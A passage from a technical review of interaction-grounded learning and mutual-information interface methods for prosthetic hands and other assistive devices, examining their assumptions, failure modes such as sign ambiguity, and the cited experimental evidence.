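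After training on 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82.2% of digits correctly. The same kind of simple linear model reached 85.6% when trained on the true reward for each guess, and 90.6% when trained on the correct label for every image. These figures are averages over 16 runs. Hiding the reward lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs, and using rewards instead of labels lowered it by five. A live version of the test, using E2G, began with 4,000 random guesses.

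The test was designed to meet all three assumptions. Ones and zeros are easy to tell apart, the feedback image depended only on whether the answer was right, and random guesses were wrong 90% of the time. The result is good evidence that the mathematics works when these assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether signals from people's muscles meet them.

Even here, training often ended at the inverted solution. The learner improves its policy and decoder in small steps, so it can get stuck on this lower peak, where every small step makes the score worse. Xie and colleagues therefore restarted training whenever the score stayed below a threshold early on. They also reversed the decoder whenever it counted more than half the feedback from random guesses as success, because most of those guesses must have been wrong.

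The reversal rule would be risky on a prosthesis. Suppose a wearer tenses after only 30% of wrong movements and 5% of right ones. When the four-movement hand moves at random, the forearm stays relaxed after 76% of movements. A decoder that correctly links relaxation with success would count all of these as successes, and the rule would wrongly invert it. A full search would still find the correct solution, because the objective gives it a score of 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.16, against at most 0.06 for an inverted one.

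### Why sorting the reactions is not enough

A simpler approach would be to group the reactions by similarity, which is called clustering, and treat one group as success. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this would work for their digit test, since zeros and ones form two obvious groups. The test therefore can't show that their method does anything clustering could not, but they use a proof to argue that it does.

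The proof uses ten versions of the digit task. In version 0, a right answer produces an image of a zero, and a wrong answer produces one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. Likewise, a right answer produces a one in version 1, and so on up to version 9. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so each digit makes up 10% of the feedback in every version. A clustering method that uses only the feedback must therefore produce the same decoder for all ten.

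Even with unlimited data, any decoder the method produces will give some digit the lowest score. In the version of the problem where that digit means success, the decoder rates failures above successes, so the policy that does best by its ratings gets every answer wrong.

Interaction-grounded learning can solve all ten versions because it also uses the contexts and actions. A wearer might have four reactions, one that follows every success and three that follow failures at random. If all four are equally common when the device moves at random, counting them doesn't reveal which one signals success. But among the movements that a 90% accurate policy would have chosen, the success reaction follows 90% instead of 25%. No policy can make any of the other three follow more than a third of its movements.

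### Random movement on a worn arm

In software, 760 random guesses do almost no harm. On the four-movement hand, about 570 of 760 random movements would be wrong. When the wearer tried to close the hand around a cup, it would open or rotate three times out of four.

The daily use recorded in *Longitudinal Case Study of Regression-Based Hand Prosthesis Control in Daily Life* (Hahne, Wilke and colleagues, 2020) suggests how long that would last. A 58-year-old man who had lost his left hand 35 years earlier took a research prosthesis home for two months. Once its fit had been corrected, he made roughly 70 to 120 single movements per hour of wear. At that rate, 760 random movements would take 6 to 11 hours, or about one to two days at the five to seven hours a day he wore the hand in the first month. The worst-case 17,000 would take three to seven weeks at the same daily use. After that, E2G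 would still make five to nine random movements an hour.

The man's own prosthesis sometimes rotated when he didn't intend it to, especially when he was in a hurry. He was unhappy enough with its control to have the rotation function removed, which also suggests how wearers might respond.

Unwanted movements seem to matter more widely too. Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, tested 20 people who had been prescribed myoelectric hands. They counted how often the hand moved when the person wasn't trying to move it, and how often it failed to respond correctly. These counts correlated with almost all of their measures of movement and gaze while the person picked up and placed a cylinder. Skill at controlling muscle signals correlated poorly with performance. The study cannot prove that unpredictability caused the worse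 performance, and it measured accidental movements, not deliberate exploration. But it gives good reason to expect that a hand programmed to explore through random movements would be very hard to use.

Random movement could also weaken the error potentials it is meant to elicit. These seem to depend on what the user expects, and someone whose prosthetic hand makes the wrong movement three times out of four will soon expect errors.

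The wearer could instead sit at a table and watch the random movements on a screen, but anyone willing to do that could do an ordinary calibration, which may be much shorter. Hahne's participant calibrated his research prosthesis with 40 seconds of data, from one contraction for each of four movements. The model needed no retraining in two months, although the team adjusted the model's thresholds. He was only one person, and an experienced user, but any method that begins with hundreds of random movements should be judged against results like his.

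### Do random movements usually fail?

The assumption that random movements usually fail is false for the simplest prostheses. For example, all of Chadwell's participants had prosthetic hands that only opened and closed. If exactly one of these movements is right each time, random choice succeeds half the time and the two peaks are the same size.

Hands with more grips look more promising. *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation* reports a home trial in which therapists let people choose from eight grips. If only one of the eight is right each time, and the other numbers stay the same as in the four-movement example, E2G needs about 730 random movements before including the logarithm. That is slightly fewer than with four movements, because random choice does worse, which more than offsets the extra options.

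But people can often pick up the same object in several ways, which makes the task easier for the wearer but harder for the algorithm to learn. If two of the eight grips would do, random choice succeeds 25% of the time and the number of movements needed rises to about 3,000. If three would do, random choice succeeds 37.5% of the time, while the best policy scores only (0.9 − 0.375) × 0.7 = 0.37. The proof requires at least 0.375, so its guarantee no longer applies.

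Later work has kept some version of this assumption. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let feedback vary with the context, but they still began with random actions and required them to succeed less than half the time in every context. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended the method to sequences of actions and kept the same condition wherever the final choice makes a difference. They tested it on an artificial problem and on records of users' bookings, not on people using assistive devices.

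### Do reactions carry enough information?

People notice when a worn device does something wrong. In *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2024) fitted eight healthy people with a motorised elbow brace that sometimes reversed direction for a quarter of a second. The participants squeezed a ball with the other hand when they felt an error, and they caught 471 of the 480 errors. But they had been told to watch for errors, and a deliberate squeeze is much easier to interpret than an unprompted reaction. Their median response time was 0.72 seconds, long enough for a controller making forty decisions a second to make about 29 more.

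Involuntary reactions are harder to decode. In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, people wore an inflatable sleeve that helped them bend their elbow. Software identified the sleeve's unexpected actions with 76.6% accuracy from EEG and 68.7% from EMG. If expected and unexpected actions were equally common in the test, these accuracies correspond to gaps of about 0.53 and 0.37, compared with 0.7 in the invented example.

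For a four-movement hand that could be right 90% of the time, a gap of 0.53 would raise the number of random movements needed at the start to about 3,500, again before the logarithm. With the EMG gap, the best policy would score 0.65 × 0.37 = 0.24, just under the required 0.25, so the guarantee would not apply. Learning might still work, because the correct peak would remain higher than the inverted one. But the researchers knew which of the sleeve's actions were unexpected, and a device that has to learn what the reactions mean by itself could easily end up with a worse decoder.

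### Do reactions depend only on success?

For muscle signals, this is the least realistic of the three assumptions. Kueper and colleagues recorded EMG because they expected people to react to the brace's errors by reflex. A reflex that resists a push presumably depends on the direction of the push, so a failed opening and a failed closing could produce different muscle activity.

The wearer's next command also gets mixed in with their reaction. In *Myoelectric Control Performance of Two Degree of Freedom Hand-Wrist Prosthesis*, a study of people with and without limb loss, EMG spiked in most channels when participants changed quickly from one motion to another. Such a spike might mean that the wearer is correcting a mistake, or equally that the hand has closed properly and the wearer is already trying to rotate it.

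Suppose the forearm always tenses when the hand closes, just from the effort of holding something, and never tenses after other movements. A policy that always closes the hand, paired with a decoder that counts tensing as success, scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A hand that is right 90% of the time scores only 0.455, so the device would learn to close the hand whatever its wearer wanted.

Xie and colleagues recognised in 2021 that brain signals often violate this assumption, and suggested statistically removing the effects of context and action before learning begins. Their 2022 paper showed that the original method can fail when the assumption doesn't hold. In a simulated task, the method had to identify from brain scans which of three digits a person was imagining, using feedback that mixed the person's judgement of each guess with their perception of the digit on the screen. It was right about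 33% of the time, no better than guessing.

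## When reactions also depend on the action, the person or the situation

Rotating a prosthetic wrist shifts the weight of the hand, and the forearm muscles inside the socket may tense to steady it, whether or not the wearer wanted the rotation. The basic form of interaction-grounded learning can wrongly treat this tensing as a sign of success.

Xie and colleagues built a small example in 2022 that shows how badly this can go. There are ten contexts and ten actions, both numbered 1 to 10, and the right action is always the one with the same number as the context. The reward R is 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. The feedback is

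y = (a + R) mod 10,

which is the last digit of a + R. Action 4, for instance, produces a 5 if it was right and a 4 if it was wrong. Anyone who knows the action can work out the reward exactly, but the original decoder receives only y.

The original method scores a policy by how far its average decoded reward exceeds that of random actions. Here the optimal policy scores 0 with every decoder that receives only the digits. The optimal policy is always right and uses all ten actions equally often, so each digit appears 10% of the time. Random actions also produce each digit 10% of the time, so the average decoded reward is the same for both.

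Now take a policy that always chooses action 1, and a decoder that counts the digit 1 as success. Action 1 is wrong in nine contexts out of ten, so the digit is 1 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random actions. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the method prefers a policy that is nearly always wrong to one that never is. (The paper prints a score of 0.9 for a decoder that counts the digit 2 as success, but that calculation treats action 1 as right in every context. The correct score for that decoder is 0.)

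### Learning about each movement separately

The remedy is to compare each movement only with itself. If a device looks only at the times when it rotated the wrist, the effect of rotation on the muscles is present in all of them, so it cannot explain why the reactions differ. Xie and colleagues' revised method works like this:

1. The device makes random movements and groups the trials by movement.
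2. For each movement, it fits a predictor f, which estimates from the control signal whether the movement will be right, and a decoder ψ, which estimates from the feedback signal whether it was right.
3. It chooses the f and ψ that agree as closely as possible on real trials and disagree as much as possible on shuffled ones. A shuffled trial combines the control signal from one trial with the feedback from another.
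4. It uses a baseline policy to decide which way round to read each decoder.
5. It trains a policy on the decoded rewards from all the movements, as in an ordinary contextual bandit.

A predictor and a decoder that both always output 0 would agree perfectly, but they would agree just as well on the shuffled trials, so including those trials removes any gain from always outputting 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four-movement hand has made 100 random inward rotations, of which the wearer wanted 25. The predictor recognises all 25 from the control signal. Because rotation itself tenses the forearm, the forearm stays relaxed after only 15 of the 25 wanted rotations and 15 of the 75 unwanted ones. The decoder counts a relaxed forearm as success:

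| | Real trials | Shuffled trials (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "right" | 15 | 7.5 |
| Predictor "right", decoder "wrong" | 10 | 17.5 |
| Predictor "wrong", decoder "right" | 15 | 22.5 |
| Both say "wrong" | 60 | 52.5 |
| Total disagreements | 25 | 40 |

Shuffling adds 15 disagreements, which is evidence that relaxation has something to do with what the wearer wanted. In general, if a movement is right a fraction ρ of the time, the disagreement on real trials minus the disagreement on shuffled ones is

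−2ρ(1 − ρ)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Here f₁ and f₀ are the predictor's average outputs when the movement is right and when it is wrong, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the decoder's. In the example this gives −2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.4 = −0.15. Making the result as negative as possible widens the gap between f₁ and f₀ and the gap between ψ₁ and ψ₀.

The result stays the same if both gaps change sign, so the sign ambiguity returns for every movement. To resolve it, the designer has to know whether each movement is mostly wrong or mostly right when the baseline policy uses it. If random inward rotations are usually wrong, the device keeps the decoder in the example because it labels only 30 of the 100 reactions as success. It would reverse the opposite decoder, which labels 70 as success.

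A single action can break this rule even when random actions usually fail. Suppose the hand can also stay still, and the wearer wants it to do so 60% of the time. If the designer assumes that staying still is usually wrong, the device will reverse a correct decoder and learn to move when the wearer wants it to stay still. The method can handle this case only if the designer knows that staying still is the exception.

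Separate learning also needs more data, because each movement can use only its own trials. The number of random trials needed for the guarantee grows with the cube of the number of movements, compared with the square in the original method. The proof also assumes that, for each movement, some decoder perfectly separates success from failure, which is far from true for a relaxed forearm in this example.

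### How well the repair works

Xie and colleagues tested the repair on standard classification datasets, in which the learner had to guess the label of each example. The feedback was a pair of numbers: the learner's guess, and whether it was right. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | All 271 datasets | The 83 large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the true reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
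| Revised method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| Original method | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The original method did worse than giving the same answer every time. The revised method performed fairly close to one that learned from the true reward, but only where it had plenty of data. The feedback was also easy to learn from, because one of its two numbers was the reward itself.

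A second test made the reward harder to infer from the feedback. The learner guessed handwritten digits, and the feedback was an image of the digit three above its guess if the guess was right and three below if it was wrong, wrapping around between 9 and 0. The revised method reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the original and 87.6% for a learner given the true reward. Both methods reached about 86% when the feedback did not also depend on which digit the learner guessed.

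The test closest to an assistive device was the simulated task with three imagined digits. Software generated the brain signals from real functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track blood oxygen in the brain. The original method did no better than guessing, while the revised method identified 89.1% of the digits with 1% noise, 76.6% with 5% and 64.3% with 10%.

The simulation had no human participants. It ran 666 trials with three brain events each, which would take a person four to five hours at the simulated timing. Xie and colleagues suggest that functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp, could replace the scanner. In November 2025, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* still described fNIRS as under-explored in reinforcement learning.

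### When people react in opposite ways

One wearer may tense after a mistake and another after a success. The revised method cannot handle both with the same decoder, because it assumes that the reaction to a given movement and outcome is the same in every context, including for every user. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) developed a version for recommender systems, where a click may mean interest from one person and irritation from another.

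The method learns to use the context and the reaction to predict which action the device took. Suppose the wearer of the four-movement hand produces the muscle pattern for "close", and the hand then makes a movement at random. Before the reaction, each movement has a probability of 25%. If only closing was right, a reaction that means success raises the probability of "close" to 100%. A reaction that means failure rules out "close" and leaves the other three movements at 33% each.

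The device therefore infers success whenever the reaction more than doubles the probability of the movement it made, here to above 50%. Failure cannot raise the probability that far as long as random movements fail more than half the time in that context. It doesn't matter whether the wearer tenses or relaxes after success, because the device checks only whether the reaction identifies one movement. On a hand that only opens and closes, failure also identifies one movement, so the method cannot tell success from failure.

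In a simulation with 100 users and 100 feedback words, half the users reversed the meaning of every word. The method correctly separated the users into two groups and the words into good and bad.

The method did less well in a commercial image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, where it increased dislikes by about 34% compared with the existing system. Maghakian and colleagues explain that people ignore most of what a recommender shows them, so active dislike is as rare and specific as active enjoyment. The method could therefore detect strong reactions but couldn't tell enjoyment from dislike.

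This could be dangerous on a prosthesis. Suppose a wearer is holding a glass and wants to rotate it. The wearer would react mildly if the hand closed tighter or rotated the wrong way, but strongly if it opened and dropped the glass. That strong reaction singles out one movement as clearly as satisfaction does, so the device would record dropping the glass as a success.

Maghakian and colleagues addressed this problem by distinguishing satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction, and by giving the learner one signal that always means dissatisfaction, such as the dislike button. Dislikes were then statistically indistinguishable from those under the existing system. Users do not have to give this signal after every bad outcome. In a simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item, and the method still learned what skipping meant. For a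 prosthesis, a stop button that the wearer presses after some of the worst mistakes might be enough. However, the simulated reactions never overlapped between the three states, and real ones would.

### A softer threshold

The doubling rule has a sharp cut-off, so a small error in the predicted probability can change the reward from 0 to 1. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a ramp. Suppose that in a given context the best movement of the four-movement hand succeeds 90% of the time, and the success rates of the other three add up to 10%. The new rule then gives no reward when the predicted probability is below about 62%, full reward above 90%, and a proportional amount in between.

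If the probabilities are accurate, the decoded reward never exceeds the true reward, and the two are equal for the best movement. The policy with the highest decoded reward is therefore also the best policy by true reward. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove a limit on regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with the best policy. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

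The proof assumes that the reaction and the context together reveal success without error. The muscle and brain signals tested on exosuits are far less reliable than that. The evidence for the ramp is also weak. In a digit task whose feedback depended on the context, the better of two algorithms reached 90.3% with the ramp and 89.4% with a sharp cut-off. Each figure averages four runs that varied by about four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to choose answers to 20,000 questions, with a language model writing the users' replies.

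### When both the movement and the situation matter

Muscle signals probably depend on both the movement and the situation, and each of these two fixes fails on the problem the other solves.

Maghakian and colleagues' method assumes that the user's reaction depends on the movement only through whether it succeeded. If rotating the wrist always produces its own pattern in the EMG, the device can identify a rotation from that pattern alone. The predicted probability of "rotate" then rises far above 50%, and the device counts every rotation as a success. If every movement produces such a pattern, the device counts them all as successes.

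Learning about each movement separately has the opposite weakness. Suppose the wearer holds the arm up in half the trials, and a raised arm is always tense, both before and after the hand moves. A predictor that detects a raised arm in the control signal and a decoder that detects tension in the feedback will agree on every real trial and disagree on half the shuffled ones. Shuffling adds 50 disagreements per 100 trials, compared with 15 for the correct solution in the earlier example, so the device learns to treat arm position as the reward.

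No method can learn rewards from feedback without some restriction on how the feedback depends on the context and the action. Xie and colleagues point out that feedback that merely repeats the context and the action gives the learner no new information, even if the two together determine the reward. Maghakian and colleagues likewise call the problem intractable when feedback can depend on both in any way. They think it may be solvable if the dependence is limited, but left this to future work.

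### Coping with corrupted feedback

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, kept the original assumption that feedback depends only on success, and asked what happens when some of the feedback violates it. Their method uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It looks for the decoder ψ that minimises

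I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β I(X, A; R_ψ),

where X is the context, A the action, Y the feedback and R_ψ the decoded reward. The first term is small when the feedback has nothing more to reveal about the context and action once the decoded reward is known, which is the original assumption written as a target. The second favours rewards that follow from the context and action over ones that follow random noise in the feedback. The number β sets the balance. A decoder and its opposite score the same, so the method picks the one that gives random guesses an average reward below one half.

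The test was the original digit task, with some of the feedback images replaced by others. Depending on the condition, a replacement was a letter showing whether the guess was right, or a digit that also depended on the guess, the context or both. The ranges below cover these four conditions:

| Share of feedback replaced | Original method | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
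| 10% | 15–25% | 65–74% |
| 20% | 15–21% | 63–69% |
| 30% | 16–25% | 43–58% |

The original method's accuracy fell to 25% when the letters "t" and "f" made up a tenth of the feedback. These letters identify a right or wrong guess as clearly as the digits they replaced, so Hu and colleagues' explanation, that the feedback no longer separates success from failure, cannot fully account for the method's collapse. The original objective would still favour the correct solution in that condition, so the training procedure probably failed to find it. This matters for a real device, which would have to use a similar procedure on much messier signals.

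The new method's accuracy also typically varied by 10 to 16 percentage points between runs when 10% of the feedback was replaced. Giving the decoder the context and action as well as the feedback lowered accuracy from 82% to 63%, even when no feedback was replaced. In a prosthesis, movement and posture would alter every reaction a little, whereas in these tests most reactions were left unchanged.

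### Tasks with many steps

All of these methods treat each choice separately, but a wearer may react only to the result of a whole series of movements. In a February 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues, the user reacts once, at the end of each task. The hidden reward is again 0 or 1, and it depends on the context, the final situation and the last action.

The learner first practises reaching each possible final situation and ignores those it can rarely reach. In each remaining situation, it tries random last actions and learns to predict the action from the context and the reaction, as in the single-step version. It then uses the decoded rewards to learn the whole sequence.

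Because of the extra exploration, regret can grow as fast as about T^(3/4), where T is the number of tasks, instead of T^(2/3). If regret actually grows as fast as these limits allow, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many tasks instead of 8.

The learner also cannot tell from reactions whether every action works in a situation or none does. Once a glass has broken on the floor, the wearer will react the same way whatever the hand does next. The reaction then gives no clue to the last action, so every action stays equally probable. The same happens when the hand reaches a soft ball that any grip can hold.

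The designer therefore has to supply a value, c, for such situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest 0 for failures, such as when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know". But their theory uses the same c for all such situations, so a hand with c = 0 would learn to avoid the soft ball as well as the broken glass.

In a simulated three-step task, the method's average reward approached 0.7 over 40,000 attempts, out of a possible 0.729. It reached 0.95 out of 1 in two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, for which a language model had written the wrong options.

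### Still no test on a person's live signals

None of these methods appears to have had a test with live EMG or EEG. The table lists what each one assumes and the data behind it:

| Version | What reactions may depend on besides success | What the designer must know | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 | Nothing | A policy that does badly | Digit images |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | The action | For each action, whether a baseline is mostly right or mostly wrong | Classification datasets, digit images, simulated fMRI |
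| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | The person and situation | That strong reactions are rare under random actions, and one signal that always means dissatisfaction | Simulated users, Facebook posts, a commercial image recommender |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Nothing in theory, though tests included some violations | That random actions usually fail | Digit images with corrupted feedback |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | The person and situation | Limits on how often actions succeed | Digit images, replies written by a language model |
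| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | The person and situation, including the final state | The same limits, and a value for states where all actions look alike | A simulated task, booking dialogues |

Recent work with brain signals still uses the older method of learning from labelled reactions first. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained a robot-control program with rewards from a decoder that already recognised error potentials. The success rate rose from 22% without this feedback to 37% at the best setting, but fell to 14% when the feedback had the most weight. Results varied widely throughout. Many systems of this kind still need calibration for each user or a decoder that adapts during use, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025).

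## Learning without a reward: how much the user's commands control

Decoding a user's reactions takes either labelled examples or assumptions about what success looks like. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) proposed a method that never estimates whether the user succeeded. The method, called the mutual information-maximizing interface (MIMI), measures how much the user's commands affect what happens next and adjusts the interface to increase that influence. A device can estimate the influence from the control signal and a record of what followed. But an interface can respond strongly to a person's commands and still not do what the person wants.

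### Measuring influence in bits

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For a command x, it is

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose a wearer tenses the forearm to close a prosthetic hand and relaxes it to open the hand. If the two commands are equally common, their entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the wearer tenses 90% of the time, the command is easier to guess and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

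If s′ is what the hand does, the mutual information between the command and the movement is

I(x; s′) = H(x) − H(x | s′),

where H(x | s′) is the uncertainty about the command that remains once we have seen the hand move. With equally common commands, the example gives these values:

| How the hand responds | Commands obeyed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually obeys | 90% | 0.53 bits |
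| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Usually does the opposite | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 1 bit |

The sign ambiguity arises again here. A hand that always does the opposite of the command scores as well as one that always obeys, because the command can still be inferred perfectly from its movement.

### The premise about noisy commands

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a keyboard. If someone scrambles the keys, each key still types exactly one letter, so the screen receives the same information from each keypress, although typing becomes much harder. They favour the usable keyboard by assuming that people give less noisy commands to an intuitive interface. People using a confusing one may guess or try several commands to see what works.

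They therefore add a second quantity, the information that passes from the current state s to the command x. It is high when the user gives varied commands overall but a predictable one in each state. The total simplifies:

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s)
= [H(x) − H(x | s)] + [H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)]
= H(x) − H(x | s, s′)
= I(x; (s, s′)).

MIMI maximises this last expression, the mutual information between the command and the change from one state to the next.

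But H(x | s), the noise in the user's commands, cancels out of the sum. Suppose the wearer always wants to change the hand's position, closing it when it is open and opening it when it is closed. Each command has its own effect, but under one interface the wearer knows which is which and under the other the wearer has to guess:

| | Wearer knows the commands | Wearer guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Information from state to command | 1 bit | 0 |
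| Information from command to next state | 0 | 1 bit |
| Total | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The score is lower when commands have no effect or when several have the same effect. It does not penalise a user's confusion as long as every command has a distinct effect. Random typing could outscore fluent typing, for example, because it uses the letters more evenly than English does. Experiments are needed to test whether the score also favours interfaces that people find easy.

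### Searching for an interface

MIMI starts with a random interface and repeats the following steps:

1. The user attempts their own tasks with the interface for ten episodes, while the software records states and commands.
2. A neural network learns to tell the command that really accompanied each change of state from a command drawn at random from the recording. How well it does this on held-out data gives an estimate of the mutual information.
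3. A statistical model uses all the scores so far to predict the scores of untried interfaces, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. The software picks the next interface by weighing a high predicted score against the value of exploring. This is called Bayesian optimisation.

The network trains for only 1,000 steps in each round to avoid keeping the user waiting. That is too few for an accurate estimate, but the search only uses the estimates to rank the interfaces.

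### What the tests involved

Reddy and colleagues give a muscle-controlled prosthesis as an example of the devices they have in mind, but they did not test one.

They began with 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies, including the gaze experiments with X2T and ASHA. The recordings covered five domains: typing by gaze, two tasks with a simulated arm, and two sets of games of Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The mutual information score predicted users' true performance in four of the five. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers averaged over users, the interface with the highest score in each domain also performed best. The earlier studies compared only a few interfaces each, and just two in at least one domain, so this result is less impressive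 than it sounds.

In a live test, 12 people steered a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. Each person used five random rotations and a mouse that MIMI adjusted for up to 300 episodes. People reached the target much faster with MIMI's interfaces than with the random ones. The score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how close the cursor stayed to the target.

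This correlation is surprisingly high, since each mouse position still has its own effect after a rotation. One possible reason is that confused users sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where some commands do nothing. Another is that a briefly trained network may learn regular behaviour more easily than erratic behaviour. If so, the result depends partly on the estimator and might not hold with a better one.

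Participants agreed more strongly that the system improved over time with MIMI (5.8 out of 7) than with the random rotations (3.3). They also felt more in control with MIMI (4.9 against 4.1), but this difference was not statistically significant.

In the last test, Reddy played Lunar Lander by hand gesture. A webcam measured the distances from the thumb to the four other fingertips, and MIMI had to learn how these distances should control the engines. After 200 episodes, Reddy usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. This shows that the search can work when there is no obvious mapping, but the only player was an expert who knew how the method worked.

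The gesture interface had eight adjustable parameters, the most in any of the live tests. A simple linear controller that turned eight channels of EMG into the motion of two joints would need at least 16. A prosthesis wearer would also have to use the bad interfaces tried during the search.

### When preventing a crash lowers the score

In one of the Lunar Lander datasets, the score initially had a strong negative correlation with success. An assistant had helped people by preventing crashes, which meant ignoring many of their commands, so those commands had little effect on the next moment and the score was low. But keeping the lander in the air let players go on influencing where it came down, which they couldn't do after a crash.

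Reddy and colleagues responded by measuring the information between a command and the state Δ steps later, instead of one step later. The correlation became positive when they set Δ to 1,000 steps, the maximum length of an episode. They also used the longest offset for one of the simulated arm tasks, and the average of 0.43 seems to include both adjustments.

They discovered the problem only because the earlier study had recorded whether people landed. Without that record, a search using the one-step score would have raised the score while favouring interfaces with which people did worse. Reddy and colleagues say the main limit on the method's generality is that choosing Δ requires knowing how soon the user wants a command to take effect.

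A prosthetic hand would need several time scales at once. A command to close the fingers should take effect immediately. But if the hand is holding a full glass and ignores a stray muscle twitch that resembles the command to open, its one-step score falls, even though the wearer can still drink from the glass a few seconds later. A long offset would credit the hand for keeping its grip, but it would also make the effect of any one command harder to trace, since the wearer gives many others in the meantime.

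The designer also has to choose which parts of the environment the score measures. For both Lunar Lander datasets, the state was only the lander's horizontal position, so the score gave no direct credit for control over its height or tilt. This choice is another judgement about what the user wants, made before the supposedly goal-free measurement begins.

### The inverted mouse

MIMI tended to settle on either a mouse that moved the cursor in the expected direction or one that moved it in exactly the opposite direction. Participants could learn to use the inverted mouse by aiming away from the target. Two of them said that rotations near 90 degrees were harder.

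People adapted to the inverted mouse and did well with it, so it was not a complete failure, but it shows that the score can't distinguish a mapping that matches people's expectations from one they have learned to work around. This matters more for a prosthetic hand, because someone who has learned to open the hand by trying to close it may revert to the natural command when a glass starts to slip.

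Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure for both. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. No score that is unaffected by swapping the goals can guarantee any level of success. The proof assumes that the person keeps giving the same commands after the rewiring. Reddy's participants changed theirs, which made the inverted mouse usable.

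One way to break the tie is to build people's expectations into the software. *LIMIT* (2023) used mutual information in the opposite direction, to learn signals that convey a robot's hidden information to a person. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) added a penalty for signals that depart from the conventions people expect. For a prosthesis, a short calibration could supply these conventions, but it would require some of the labelled data that MIMI was meant to avoid.

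### Keeping options open

A related approach is to preserve what a person could do, instead of measuring what their current commands do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between actions and a future state, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. When outcomes are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach, so someone who can reach eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

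Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to help people without inferring their goals. In one simulation, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks:

| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
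| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so the assistant never corrected the mistake. An assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal than with a goal-inferring assistant that had a short, correct list of goals.

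Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, with a software copilot that could override their commands. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included this measure as a bonus, and in 17% when it did not.

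The gain is substantial, but it did not come from empowerment alone. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing at the right place, and Du and colleagues chose the weight of the empowerment bonus by testing which value produced the most landings with simulated pilots. The study therefore better supports adding empowerment to a known reward than replacing that reward with empowerment.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that works in larger environments. It measures the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, computed from how the person actually behaves. This avoids fixing a single Δ, but the designer still chooses a discount factor γ, which sets the average delay at 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

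They also proved that, for a sufficiently long horizon, this kind of empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward that people achieve. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. A prosthesis wearer's goals are far from evenly spread, because holding a cup upright matters far more than holding it at most other angles.

In a cooking game with no human players, their assistant helped a simulated partner score 91 in a cramped kitchen. The partner scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with Du's method.

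### When more control is not what the user wants

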